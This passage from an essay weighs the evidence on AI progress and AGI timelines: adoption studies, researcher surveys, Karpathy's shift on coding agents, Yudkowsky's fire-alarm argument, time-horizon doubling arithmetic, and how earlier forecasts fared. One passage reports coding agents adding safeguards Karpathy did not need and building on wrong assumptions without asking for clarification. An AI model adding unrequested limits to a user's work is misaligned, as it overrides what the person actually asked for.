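A more concrete example is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. Its developers reported using AI to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. No team of ordinary size could do that by hand, and neither could a system that only sorted inputs into categories. But a port is unusually well suited to AI, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two automatically. The result is weaker evidence of how fast AI could design a new product whose users don't yet know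 what they want. It is also self-reported by a company that sells the tool.

### Adoption or ability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for the gap between test scores and economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes longer because companies have to train staff, change procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. They compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to redesign their buildings and working methods around electricity.

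Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly even if models become much better, because they think the effects will depend on how quickly AI is adopted. They don't claim that today's models can already do every job. They also criticise benchmarks, pointing out that a lawyer's work doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions.

The rival explanation is that AI has little effect because it still can't do most of the work well enough. A company that tries an agent, finds mistakes in every third report and goes back to its old methods has judged the product correctly, rather than being slow to adopt it. If this is the main obstacle, the economic effects could grow quickly once models become reliable, without decades of reorganisation.

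The Remote Labor Index supports this second explanation, at least for the agents of 2025. A client who orders an animation from a freelancer doesn't need to reorganise a company to use it, yet the agents' work was almost never acceptable. METR's review of pull requests also supports it where the code failed to solve the problem, but not where the code only broke a project's style rules.

He and colleagues provide evidence for both explanations. The company had every incentive to use AI and paid for as much as its developers wanted, but it still took ten months to approach its target and had to rebuild its review process, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure isn't statistically significant. Since the same company runs both, its general willingness to adopt AI can't explain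 the difference. The models may work less well on old, complicated code, although the newer projects also use more modern programming languages.

Human review is harder to classify. The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured is partly a limit on models' ability, even though it appears in the data as a shortage of human time. People review code because it contains mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues found that models are poor at telling which of their own attempts have failed. If models became reliable enough, companies could safely review less. Narayanan and Kapoor can still call review a slow institution that AI has yet to change.

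The best way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether output grows when the model improves or when people have had more time to adapt. Demirer and colleagues followed programmers who had adopted the agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The agent's effect on the number of commits they made was stable for months, then rose sharply after a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out. Early users of a 2022 autocomplete tool, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the increase came more from better models than from practice.

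He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of new models. When they repeated their calculation with an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found an effect as large as for the real releases. An increase that follows a model's launch therefore isn't necessarily due to the model. A company could separate the two effects by giving a random half of its teams each new model while the others kept the old one for a year. If the first group pulled ahead immediately, that would show that the old model's ability had been limiting their output. Steady growth in the second group would show how much people gain from practice with an unchanged tool.

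## What practitioners say, and how far it counts as evidence

People who work with machine learning disagree about how good it is, partly because their jobs expose them to different systems and different failures. A professor who studies automated reasoning sees different ones from an engineer who maintains a fraud detector, a researcher at OpenAI or a programmer who uses a coding agent, and surveys have mostly reached professors.

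### Academic researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a study of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents to this much-quoted survey thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

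The respondents judged only whether developers could reach AGI by doing more of what they already do. They didn't say when AGI might arrive, whether another route might work, or how useful today's systems are. Someone who expects AGI in 2030, after one more invention that lets models keep learning, could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who expects it in 2130. The respondents may also have had different definitions of AGI in mind.

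"Current approaches" is vague too. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AI in ten years would probably still be a giant neural network trained in the same basic way, but with better algorithms, more data and better hardware. One reader would call that scaling up current approaches, and another would say the better algorithms make it a new approach.

Press reports made the result sound more definite. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented a question about every current method as one about large language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* described a panel of hundreds of researchers who thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and a researcher can think scaling is insufficient without thinking it is a mistake.

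The respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents.

The same problem affects another popular figure from the survey. Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the study that he chaired, reports that 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Only 36% of the sample, or about 171 people, answered these questions, so about 135 people disagreed, which is 28% of the whole sample. Brooks warns readers about this self-selection. The statement also didn't specify whose perception, and someone who thinks the public underestimates AI would have disagreed with it too. But 74% said that hype was driving the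 direction of research, so most of those who disagreed were probably thinking of exaggeration.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the study, gave Live Science a technical reason for his doubts. Current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. He thinks such circuits represent concepts poorly, because they have to be enormous, need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. His example is Go, in which ordinary players can beat programs that people had considered superhuman.

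A model that writes out its reasoning is less restricted than Russell's argument suggests, because it can build on its earlier output and spread a long calculation over many passes through the network. The Go example is harder to answer, because it shows that a program can play better than any champion and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

Many of the respondents wanted a different kind of system. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a machine with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (manipulating explicit facts and rules). Around 60% of those who answered the questions on factual accuracy and trustworthiness disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. An agent that writes and runs a program already combines a neural network with a symbolic technique, but the survey doesn't show whether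 the respondents would consider that enough.

The survey is also old for this field. AAAI published it in March 2025, before GPT-5 and before agents could do much useful programming. Live Science listed the absence of GPT-5 among the signs that progress was stalling, but OpenAI released the model that August. Later models have almost completed the ARC and FrontierMath tests. These advances are strong evidence against the claim that progress had stalled, but weaker evidence against the view of the 76%, because some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and better memory, which the respondents may not have regarded as scaling.

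### The 2022 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had asked researchers a more open question three years earlier, in 97 interviews held in February and March 2022. Nearly all the interviewees had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 38 were doctoral students. The interviewer described recent progress and then systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or AI scientist. The interviewees said whether they thought this would ever happen and, if so, when.

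At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that general intelligence would arrive. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. These figures total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. Another 22% of the interviewees thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

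This doesn't conflict with the AAAI result, because a researcher can believe both that AGI will come eventually and that today's methods won't be enough to produce it.

In early 2022, "current progress" meant GPT-3, since ChatGPT did not come out until that November. None of the interviewees who worked on language processing placed AGI within 50 years, apart from any who gave a very wide range. They were the closest to the technology that was about to take off, but this evidently didn't make them expect rapid progress. The group was small, and their forecasts could still turn out to be right.

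Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the people invited from the two conferences agreed to take part. Those who agreed were more likely to be sociable, to want to help or to want the payment, and to have the time. The interview percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what researchers in general believed, though the interviews are good evidence of the reasons participants gave.

### Engineers who maintain deployed systems

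People who hold the narrow-tool view usually cite the experience of engineers who keep systems running, but neither survey reports those engineers' answers separately. The corporate respondents in the AAAI survey worked in research, and Gates recruited people who write conference papers. There is therefore no data to support a claim that most engineers think AI is overrated, or that they don't.

These engineers are worth listening to mainly because they see what happens after a launch. A research team can report a test score and move on, but the engineers are still there when a supplier changes the format of its records, customers find a way around the system, or a hospital discovers that most of its alarms are false. They also know how much ordinary software and human checking it takes to keep the results acceptable, which customers rarely see.

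Practitioners' jobs can also distort their picture of a system. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a month and gets 99% of them right. An engineer spends the month on the 1,000 failures and has no reason to look at the 99,000 successes. The engineer learns in detail how the system fails but may greatly overestimate how often it does. A salesperson who shows ten successful cases to every customer may underestimate it.

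The roboticist Brooks has kept his doubts through several generations of AI, from 2017 to 2026. In his AAAI chapter, he writes that since researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in 1956, excitement has repeatedly outrun results, and funding has then dried up for all or part of the field. The historian Thomas Haigh, whom he cites, blames a burst bubble of hype for the "AI winter" of the late 1980s.

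In one of the chapter's examples, social scientists studied which other jobs truck drivers could take once self-driving trucks had replaced them, but the trucks didn't arrive in the predicted time. The researchers had relied on someone else's forecast, so they did careful work on a problem that didn't yet exist.

The chapter also borrows a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, almost anything people said about vehicles would be true of only a few kinds. People use "AI" in a similarly broad way, so when they read that one program has made a scientific discovery, they expect more from the chatbot on their bank's website.

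This history is a good reason to distrust confident announcements, but it can't show that the present ones are wrong. There have been only a few such cycles, and even by the chapter's account, the field kept delivering important technology throughout. Brooks's argument that new technology spreads slowly has better support, from cases such as Waymo's, but it has little bearing on what a model can do in a test.

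### Staff of AI laboratories

People who work at the leading AI companies are generally the most optimistic; Brockman, for example, has forecast AGI within a couple of years. Their best argument is that they know things outsiders don't. They use models before the public does, and they have watched several generations improve at the same tasks. A professor who tried a model last year may be describing a system that the company has already replaced twice.

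They also have a theory about why progress could speed up, which Patel described to Karpathy in October 2025. If a coding agent can write a whole application, a company could run a thousand or a million copies to look for small improvements to the next model. That model would then look for further improvements. Whether this works depends on how well agents do original research, which laboratory staff are in the best position to know.

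Claims by employees of AI companies are also hard to trust, because their employers profit from the excitement and outsiders usually can't check the claims. Russell told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake and could only "double down". Even sincere employees can be affected by this. People who doubt that a company will succeed are less likely to join it and more likely to leave, so those who remain will tend to be believers.

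### Software developers

Programmers have used language models for more paid work than almost any other profession, and many use tools they don't trust. In the 2025 edition of a large annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was about answers that are almost right. The survey records how programmers felt about the tools available in mid-2025.

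It can be perfectly reasonable to use a tool without trusting it. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code, or ten minutes to instruct an agent and check what it produces. If the agent gets it right 70% of the time, and the programmer writes the code by hand whenever it fails, the job takes an average of

10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes

The agent saves time if it succeeds more than one time in six. This assumes that the programmer notices every mistake in those ten minutes. Missed mistakes cause problems later, perhaps in someone else's work, which makes the harm easy to overlook.

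Some developers have gone much further. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) mentions a developer at OpenAI who no longer writes any code by hand and predicts that companies will soon lose track of what their own programs contain. A Google engineer also reported large gains in productivity. Both work for companies that sell coding models. But the prediction about losing track is unlikely to help sell those models, and it raises a problem that counting finished tasks would miss.

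### Practitioners compared with the public

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey in which practitioners thought more highly of AI than the public did on most questions. This counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people sceptical of it. The survey, conducted in 2025, covered academics, people in the AI industry and members of the public. Loakman and Lin excluded practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below the middle of a five-point scale, along with some other responses, which left 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public.

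Most of the public (83%) thought that AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For its future effect, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners gave a negative answer. More than half of the public (56%) saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed, such as healthcare, education and research, but only 21% of practitioners shared that view.

These questions are about whether AI is good for people, and someone can think a technology is both powerful and harmful. The question about creativity is more relevant to the narrow-tool view. Among the public, 74% strongly denied that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may use a weaker definition, which counts new combinations of old ideas as creative. About half of each group strongly rejected the idea that models are capable of thought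 and consciousness or ever will be.

Loakman and Lin's sample was small and mostly European, and they recruited it through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Nearly a third of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI. A much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center, with more than 5,000 members of the public and 1,000 people who had published on AI, found a difference in the same direction, with the experts far more optimistic about AI's effects. Loakman and Lin didn't ask how reliable the systems are or when AGI might arrive.

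### Karpathy's change of view

Karpathy reversed his opinion of coding agents within about two months and gave his reasons both times. In October 2025, he disagreed with people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents, and thought this would be the decade of agents instead. He already used Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and called them extremely impressive.

Patel asked Karpathy what would take ten years. Karpathy answered that an agent ought to be like an employee or an intern, and that people didn't hire one today because "they just don't work". He said the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, and couldn't use a computer properly. So the famous phrase was about agents replacing an employee. He judged coding agents separately later in the interview, based mostly on one project.

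Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. It trains a model on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated functions. He could clean up their code, but he found the agents "not net useful" and preferred autocomplete, which finishes a line that he has started.

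The agents had been more helpful elsewhere. They wrote routine code for a report and helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a language he didn't know well. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to compare the two. This fits his general view that agents did best with code that is common on the internet.

He based his estimate that AGI was a decade away partly on abilities that language models lacked altogether. For example, he thinks that people transfer part of the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and language models have no equivalent. He had also watched people make predictions for about 15 years and had developed a feeling for how they turn out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade".

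He doubted that any single breakthrough would be enough because of an experiment he had run a few years earlier. He had rebuilt a neural network from 1989 that recognised handwritten digits and added the algorithms invented in the 33 years since. The newer algorithms halved its error rate, but to improve it further he needed about ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together. This is a reason to expect gradual progress, but it doesn't support a forecast of ten years over one of five or twenty.

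By January 2026 his working habits had changed. The Decoder reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. On 26 February, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the models had become much better at staying coherent and persisting through long tasks, but added that there were "a number of asterisks".

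His January post had listed many of the remaining faults. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they didn't ask for clarification or object when they should have. They might write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do, then shorten it as soon as he asked. He advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk" whenever the code mattered. He had already complained about unnecessary complexity in October. In January the agents still had some of their old faults, but they now saved him more work than they caused.

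Demirer and colleagues found that early users' output jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This supports his timing, so he had probably noticed a real improvement in the tools.

Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he would work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He said the next few years of work on language models would be "especially formative".

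Karpathy withdrew his judgement of coding agents, but the passages that The Decoder and Willison quote are about programming, and he neither repeats nor revises his AGI estimate in them. The phrase "especially formative" is compatible with almost any date for AGI. His scepticism about AGI is therefore best cited as his opinion in October 2025, and the claim that he now expects AGI soon would need a statement from him to support it.

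But the two judgements weren't entirely separate. When Patel suggested that the agents' trouble with nanochat made rapid self-improvement less likely, Karpathy agreed that this was part of the reason for his longer timeline. He said the models weren't good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is the kind researchers need to build better models. Seven months later he took a job in which Claude was supposed to help with this kind of research. He may think only that it is worth trying, but one reason for his estimate had become weaker, while his point about long-term memory was unaffected.

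### How much weight the testimony deserves

One way to judge a statement is to consider how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. In terms of odds,

(odds after the statement) = (odds before) × *P*(statement | true) / *P*(statement | false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new agent can handle difficult programming, and an employee of the company that makes it says that it can. If employees would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, the reader should multiply the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the estimate to only about 27%. Now suppose the claim comes instead from an independent programmer who has publicly dismissed such agents. If that programmer would say it 60% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it isn't, the odds should be multiplied by 12, which raises the estimate to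 75%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why Karpathy's words in early 2026 counted for so much as evidence. He had criticised the agents a few months before, he admitted that the change hurt his ego, and he didn't yet work for a company that sold them. Now that he does, his praise of Claude should count for less and his criticism for more.

Sceptics have interests too. A professor whose methods have gone out of fashion gains if funders decide that language models are a dead end. Of the people who answered the AAAI questions on factual accuracy, 73% rated research into new kinds of neural network as important or very important, and some of them presumably do such research. A programmer may not want to believe that a machine can do work that took years to learn. Karpathy noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading. These interests don't make the sceptics' arguments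 wrong, and Russell's point about gaps would be equally strong or weak if he had no stake in the matter.

Out-of-date experience probably distorts opinions at least as much as money does. In the AAAI survey, only 29% of people who used AI agents used language models for them, though this was the most common technique. Many of the respondents can't have known much about how agents based on language models behaved, even in early 2025. The problem is worse for anyone who tried a tool once, found it useless and never went back. Karpathy's October judgement was probably right about the agents he had used, but two months later it was wrong about the newest ones.

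Practitioners also generalise from their own field. Karpathy pointed out that nanochat was unusual code, so an agent that failed there might have done well on an ordinary website. Programmers impressed by agents can make the opposite mistake and expect too much of them in other fields, since a computer can automatically test a program but not a legal strategy or a lesson plan. People can also misjudge their own speed by a wide margin, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. It may be significant that when Karpathy described what he had gained, he stressed the projects he could now take on rather than the time he saved.

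Surveying more people doesn't remove these problems. The 475 people who answered the AAAI survey go to the same conferences and read many of the same papers. If one of them is wrong about scaling, others may well be wrong for the same reason, and averaging their answers would repeat the mistake.

Practitioners' reports from their own work are much better evidence than their general verdicts, especially if they name the tool, the date and the task. Karpathy, for example, said that agents kept replacing his code for combining the results of eight processors. No benchmark score would have revealed that failure, and anyone can give a newer agent the same task to see whether it also replaces the code. The general verdict that "agents don't work" was out of date within months.

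## From present limits to forecasts of general intelligence

Practitioners can report what a system fails to do this year. To conclude from this that general intelligence is far off, they need an argument that people who hold the narrow-tool view seldom write out in full:

1. Current systems lack certain capacities, such as learning lasting skills from their work.
2. General intelligence requires those capacities.
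3. Present methods won't supply them soon.
4. So general intelligence is not near.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone could soon find a new method that supplies the missing capacities. A sceptic also has to believe that nobody will. Uncertainty about each premise further weakens the argument. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of the first premise, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 60% sure of the third if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. AGI could still be far off for some other reason, such as a law that stops its development, but this argument alone wouldn't justify much confidence that it is.

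### Which capacities are missing, and whether AGI needs them

Lists of missing capacities go out of date quickly. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, named conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. She also wrote that deep learning systems often couldn't learn the abstract concepts they would need to transfer their knowledge to new tasks. That describes the models that solved the ARC games in 2026 much less accurately. Some apparent gaps are also caused by the harness, as Astra's two scores showed.

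A sceptic can reply that every new model has still lacked continual learning. So current systems do lack some capacities, but anyone who bases a forecast on such a gap has to name the missing capacity and check whether a recent model still lacks it.

Whether AGI requires these capacities depends on the definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one that mentions no mental capacity. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be for sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A model that worked from written notes could therefore qualify.

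But "every occupation" includes those in which people learn mostly from experience they can't put into words. An agent that had to reread thousands of pages before each decision might also cost far more than the limit of five times a person's pay. So lasting learning may be necessary in practice even though the definition doesn't require it.

The claim about present methods is the hardest to assess, and experts have not been good at judging which methods will work. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that 170 of 549 invited experts answered. Respondents could choose any number of research approaches that might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs. Neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms taken from neuroscience. Only 35.5%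 chose large data sets. Nearly all the systems that have since made AGI seem close are large neural networks trained on enormous data sets. The experts may still be right, since a machine able to do most human jobs may need the other approaches too, but few of them seem to have expected the progress that large networks and data sets would bring over the next ten years.

### A level of ability and a rate of progress

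A date depends on how fast systems improve as well as on how good they are now. If ability doubles every *d* months, the time needed to get from level *a* to a higher level *b* is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*b*/*a*)

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in spring 2026 had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. A working year has about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, close to METR's rate since 2023, seven doublings take 28 months. At seven months per doubling, close to the average since 2019, they take 49 months. Counting from May 2026, the time horizon would reach a working year in September 2028 at the faster rate and in June 2030 at the slower one.

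An engineer and a colleague can agree on every fact about current agents, even if the engineer says agents can't be trusted with more than two days' work and the colleague expects them to manage year-long projects by 2030.

These dates assume a 50% success rate, and an agent that fails half the time can't replace an employee. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working year from there would take more than nine doublings, or 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower one. METR's tasks are also tidier than a year of real work, which includes vague requests and changes of plan.

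The trend may also bend. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*t* = *d* × (*qⁿ* − 1) / (*q* − 1)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, seven doublings take 38 months. If each takes 25% longer, they take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time, seven doublings take only 21 months, and even an infinite number would take no more than 40. The 40-month limit isn't believable, but it shows how strongly the result depends on small changes in the doubling time, which a few years of noisy measurements can't rule out.

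The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, now relies less on time horizons partly for this reason. People disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up as models improve. The group also isn't sure that reaching any finite horizon would mean AI could replace a company's programmers.

### Yudkowsky on the difficulty of today's tools

Many engineers think AGI is distant because they know how hard it is to get anything in machine learning to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this experience is almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that researchers who call AGI decades away are estimating how long it would take them to build it with their present tools.

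However, tools improve quickly. After asking people on Twitter, Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Leading engineers don't feel the work getting easier, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult. Their work would feel equally hard whether AGI were two years away or fifty.

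Yudkowsky also gave historical examples of experts misjudging how close a breakthrough was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. Both men were working at the front of their field. Yudkowsky argued that outsiders are in a worse position, since the date depends on what the best-informed team knows rather than the average researcher.

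At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. Within months, a new method had scored up to 70%. The Winograd prediction held for the two years, but language models passed 90% by the end of 2019.

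If the panellists couldn't confidently list what would be impossible in two years, they had little basis for saying what would be impossible in twenty. Karpathy's quick change of mind about coding agents also supports Yudkowsky's argument.

But flight and nuclear power both arrived. Physicists were right when they said in the 1950s that commercial fusion power was decades away. Yudkowsky accepts that sixty years earlier people were already saying AI was fifty years away, and his argument gives no reason to think AGI is close. It also counts against confident short forecasts, since he says people can rarely time such developments more than a year or two ahead.

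A reader commenting below the essay explains why a forecast can reasonably stay the same for years. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. Similarly, if AGI needs one more breakthrough, which has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, the expected wait is 20 years no matter how long people have already waited. The chance that it arrives within five years is 23%. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs, and at most one can arrive each year, the chance of getting both within five years is about 2%.

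A sceptic who could show that AGI requires several separate inventions would therefore have a strong case. Karpathy's list of missing abilities is an attempt to show this, but nobody knows how many of those abilities developers could replace with engineering, or whether one advance would supply several of them.

### First steps and trends that stop

Today's successes, like today's difficulties, may be a poor guide to how far away general intelligence is. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, called the assumption that every improvement in a program is progress towards AI the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes a comparison that Dreyfus borrowed from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the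 moon.

A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing. Mitchell describes a similar case from the 1980s, when companies built expert systems from rules that human specialists wrote down. The systems worked well on some problems, and these early successes gave no sign that they would fail in unfamiliar situations. They failed because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never put into rules.

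Brooks used his Frisbee example to make the related point that a machine's success at one task is weak evidence of wider competence. A forecaster who sees a model win a gold medal in mathematics would be wrong to conclude that it has nearly all the abilities of a young mathematician.

Brooks also distrusts extrapolated trends. When he was raising research money at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much music storage an iPod offered for about $400. Storage doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate an iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best model that year had 128. Growth had stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Brooks said exponential growth can end because it meets a physical limit or because customers stop wanting more, and that some growth was never exponential. He argued that progress in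 AI was never exponential, since deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and no law determined when the next advance would come.

Customers are unlikely to lose interest in agents that can do longer tasks, but money, electricity or data may limit the growth in task length. The warning about false exponentials was more convincing in 2017, when there was no long series of measurements to extrapolate. METR's measurements now range from tasks of a few seconds for 2019 models to tasks of at least 16 hours.

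That series also weakens the comparison with the monkey, because year-long and two-day tasks differ in length, which METR measures, while a tree and a rocket have little in common. Still, a year-long project may require something that a two-day one doesn't, such as learning from the mistakes of the first month. If so, the trend would slow at the length where this begins to matter. It did not slow up to 16 hours, which is some evidence against a barrier at short lengths but almost none about a barrier at several months.

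Dreyfus also underestimated some machines. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played at an amateur level. Dreyfus's logical point about first steps doesn't depend on that prediction, but his mistake shows that someone can recognise other people's overconfidence and still be overconfident about what machines can't do.

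### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecasts were too optimistic. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

Driverless cars are a more recent case. Mitchell quotes a 2015 headline in *The Guardian* that people would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. In 2016, *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Waymo had roughly 4,000 in October 2026. The forecasters were wrong mainly about reliability and deployment, since cars had already driven themselves well in demonstrations.

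A collection of quotations can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. A fairer test asks many people the same questions in advance and scores all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By 2025 there were answers to 38 of its 172 questions, and the results appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

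The participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The four errors are related, since anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have been wrong on all of them.

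Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors weren't always on the side of caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual participants also did no better than they would have by predicting no change or by extending the current trend. Those who were more accurate about the near future didn't hold noticeably different views about risks later in the century.

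More recent AI forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress through the end of 2025. Many of them were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
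| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI's o3 appeared around the time of the survey and raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so some forecasters started from higher figures than those in the table. Epoch AI was puzzled that the programming score didn't rise further and doubted that faulty questions were the cause. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's questions, which suggests that they probably were the cause.

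Even this optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half, which counts against the idea that enthusiasts always overestimate AI's commercial success. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a forecaster's accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't show whether to believe their date for AGI.

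*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody's calibration can be checked. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Chen and colleagues might judge that prediction correct, but Marcus might disagree.

### Why current forecasts differ

Many of the best-known forecasts have different targets:

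| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead, August 2026) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts, spring 2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
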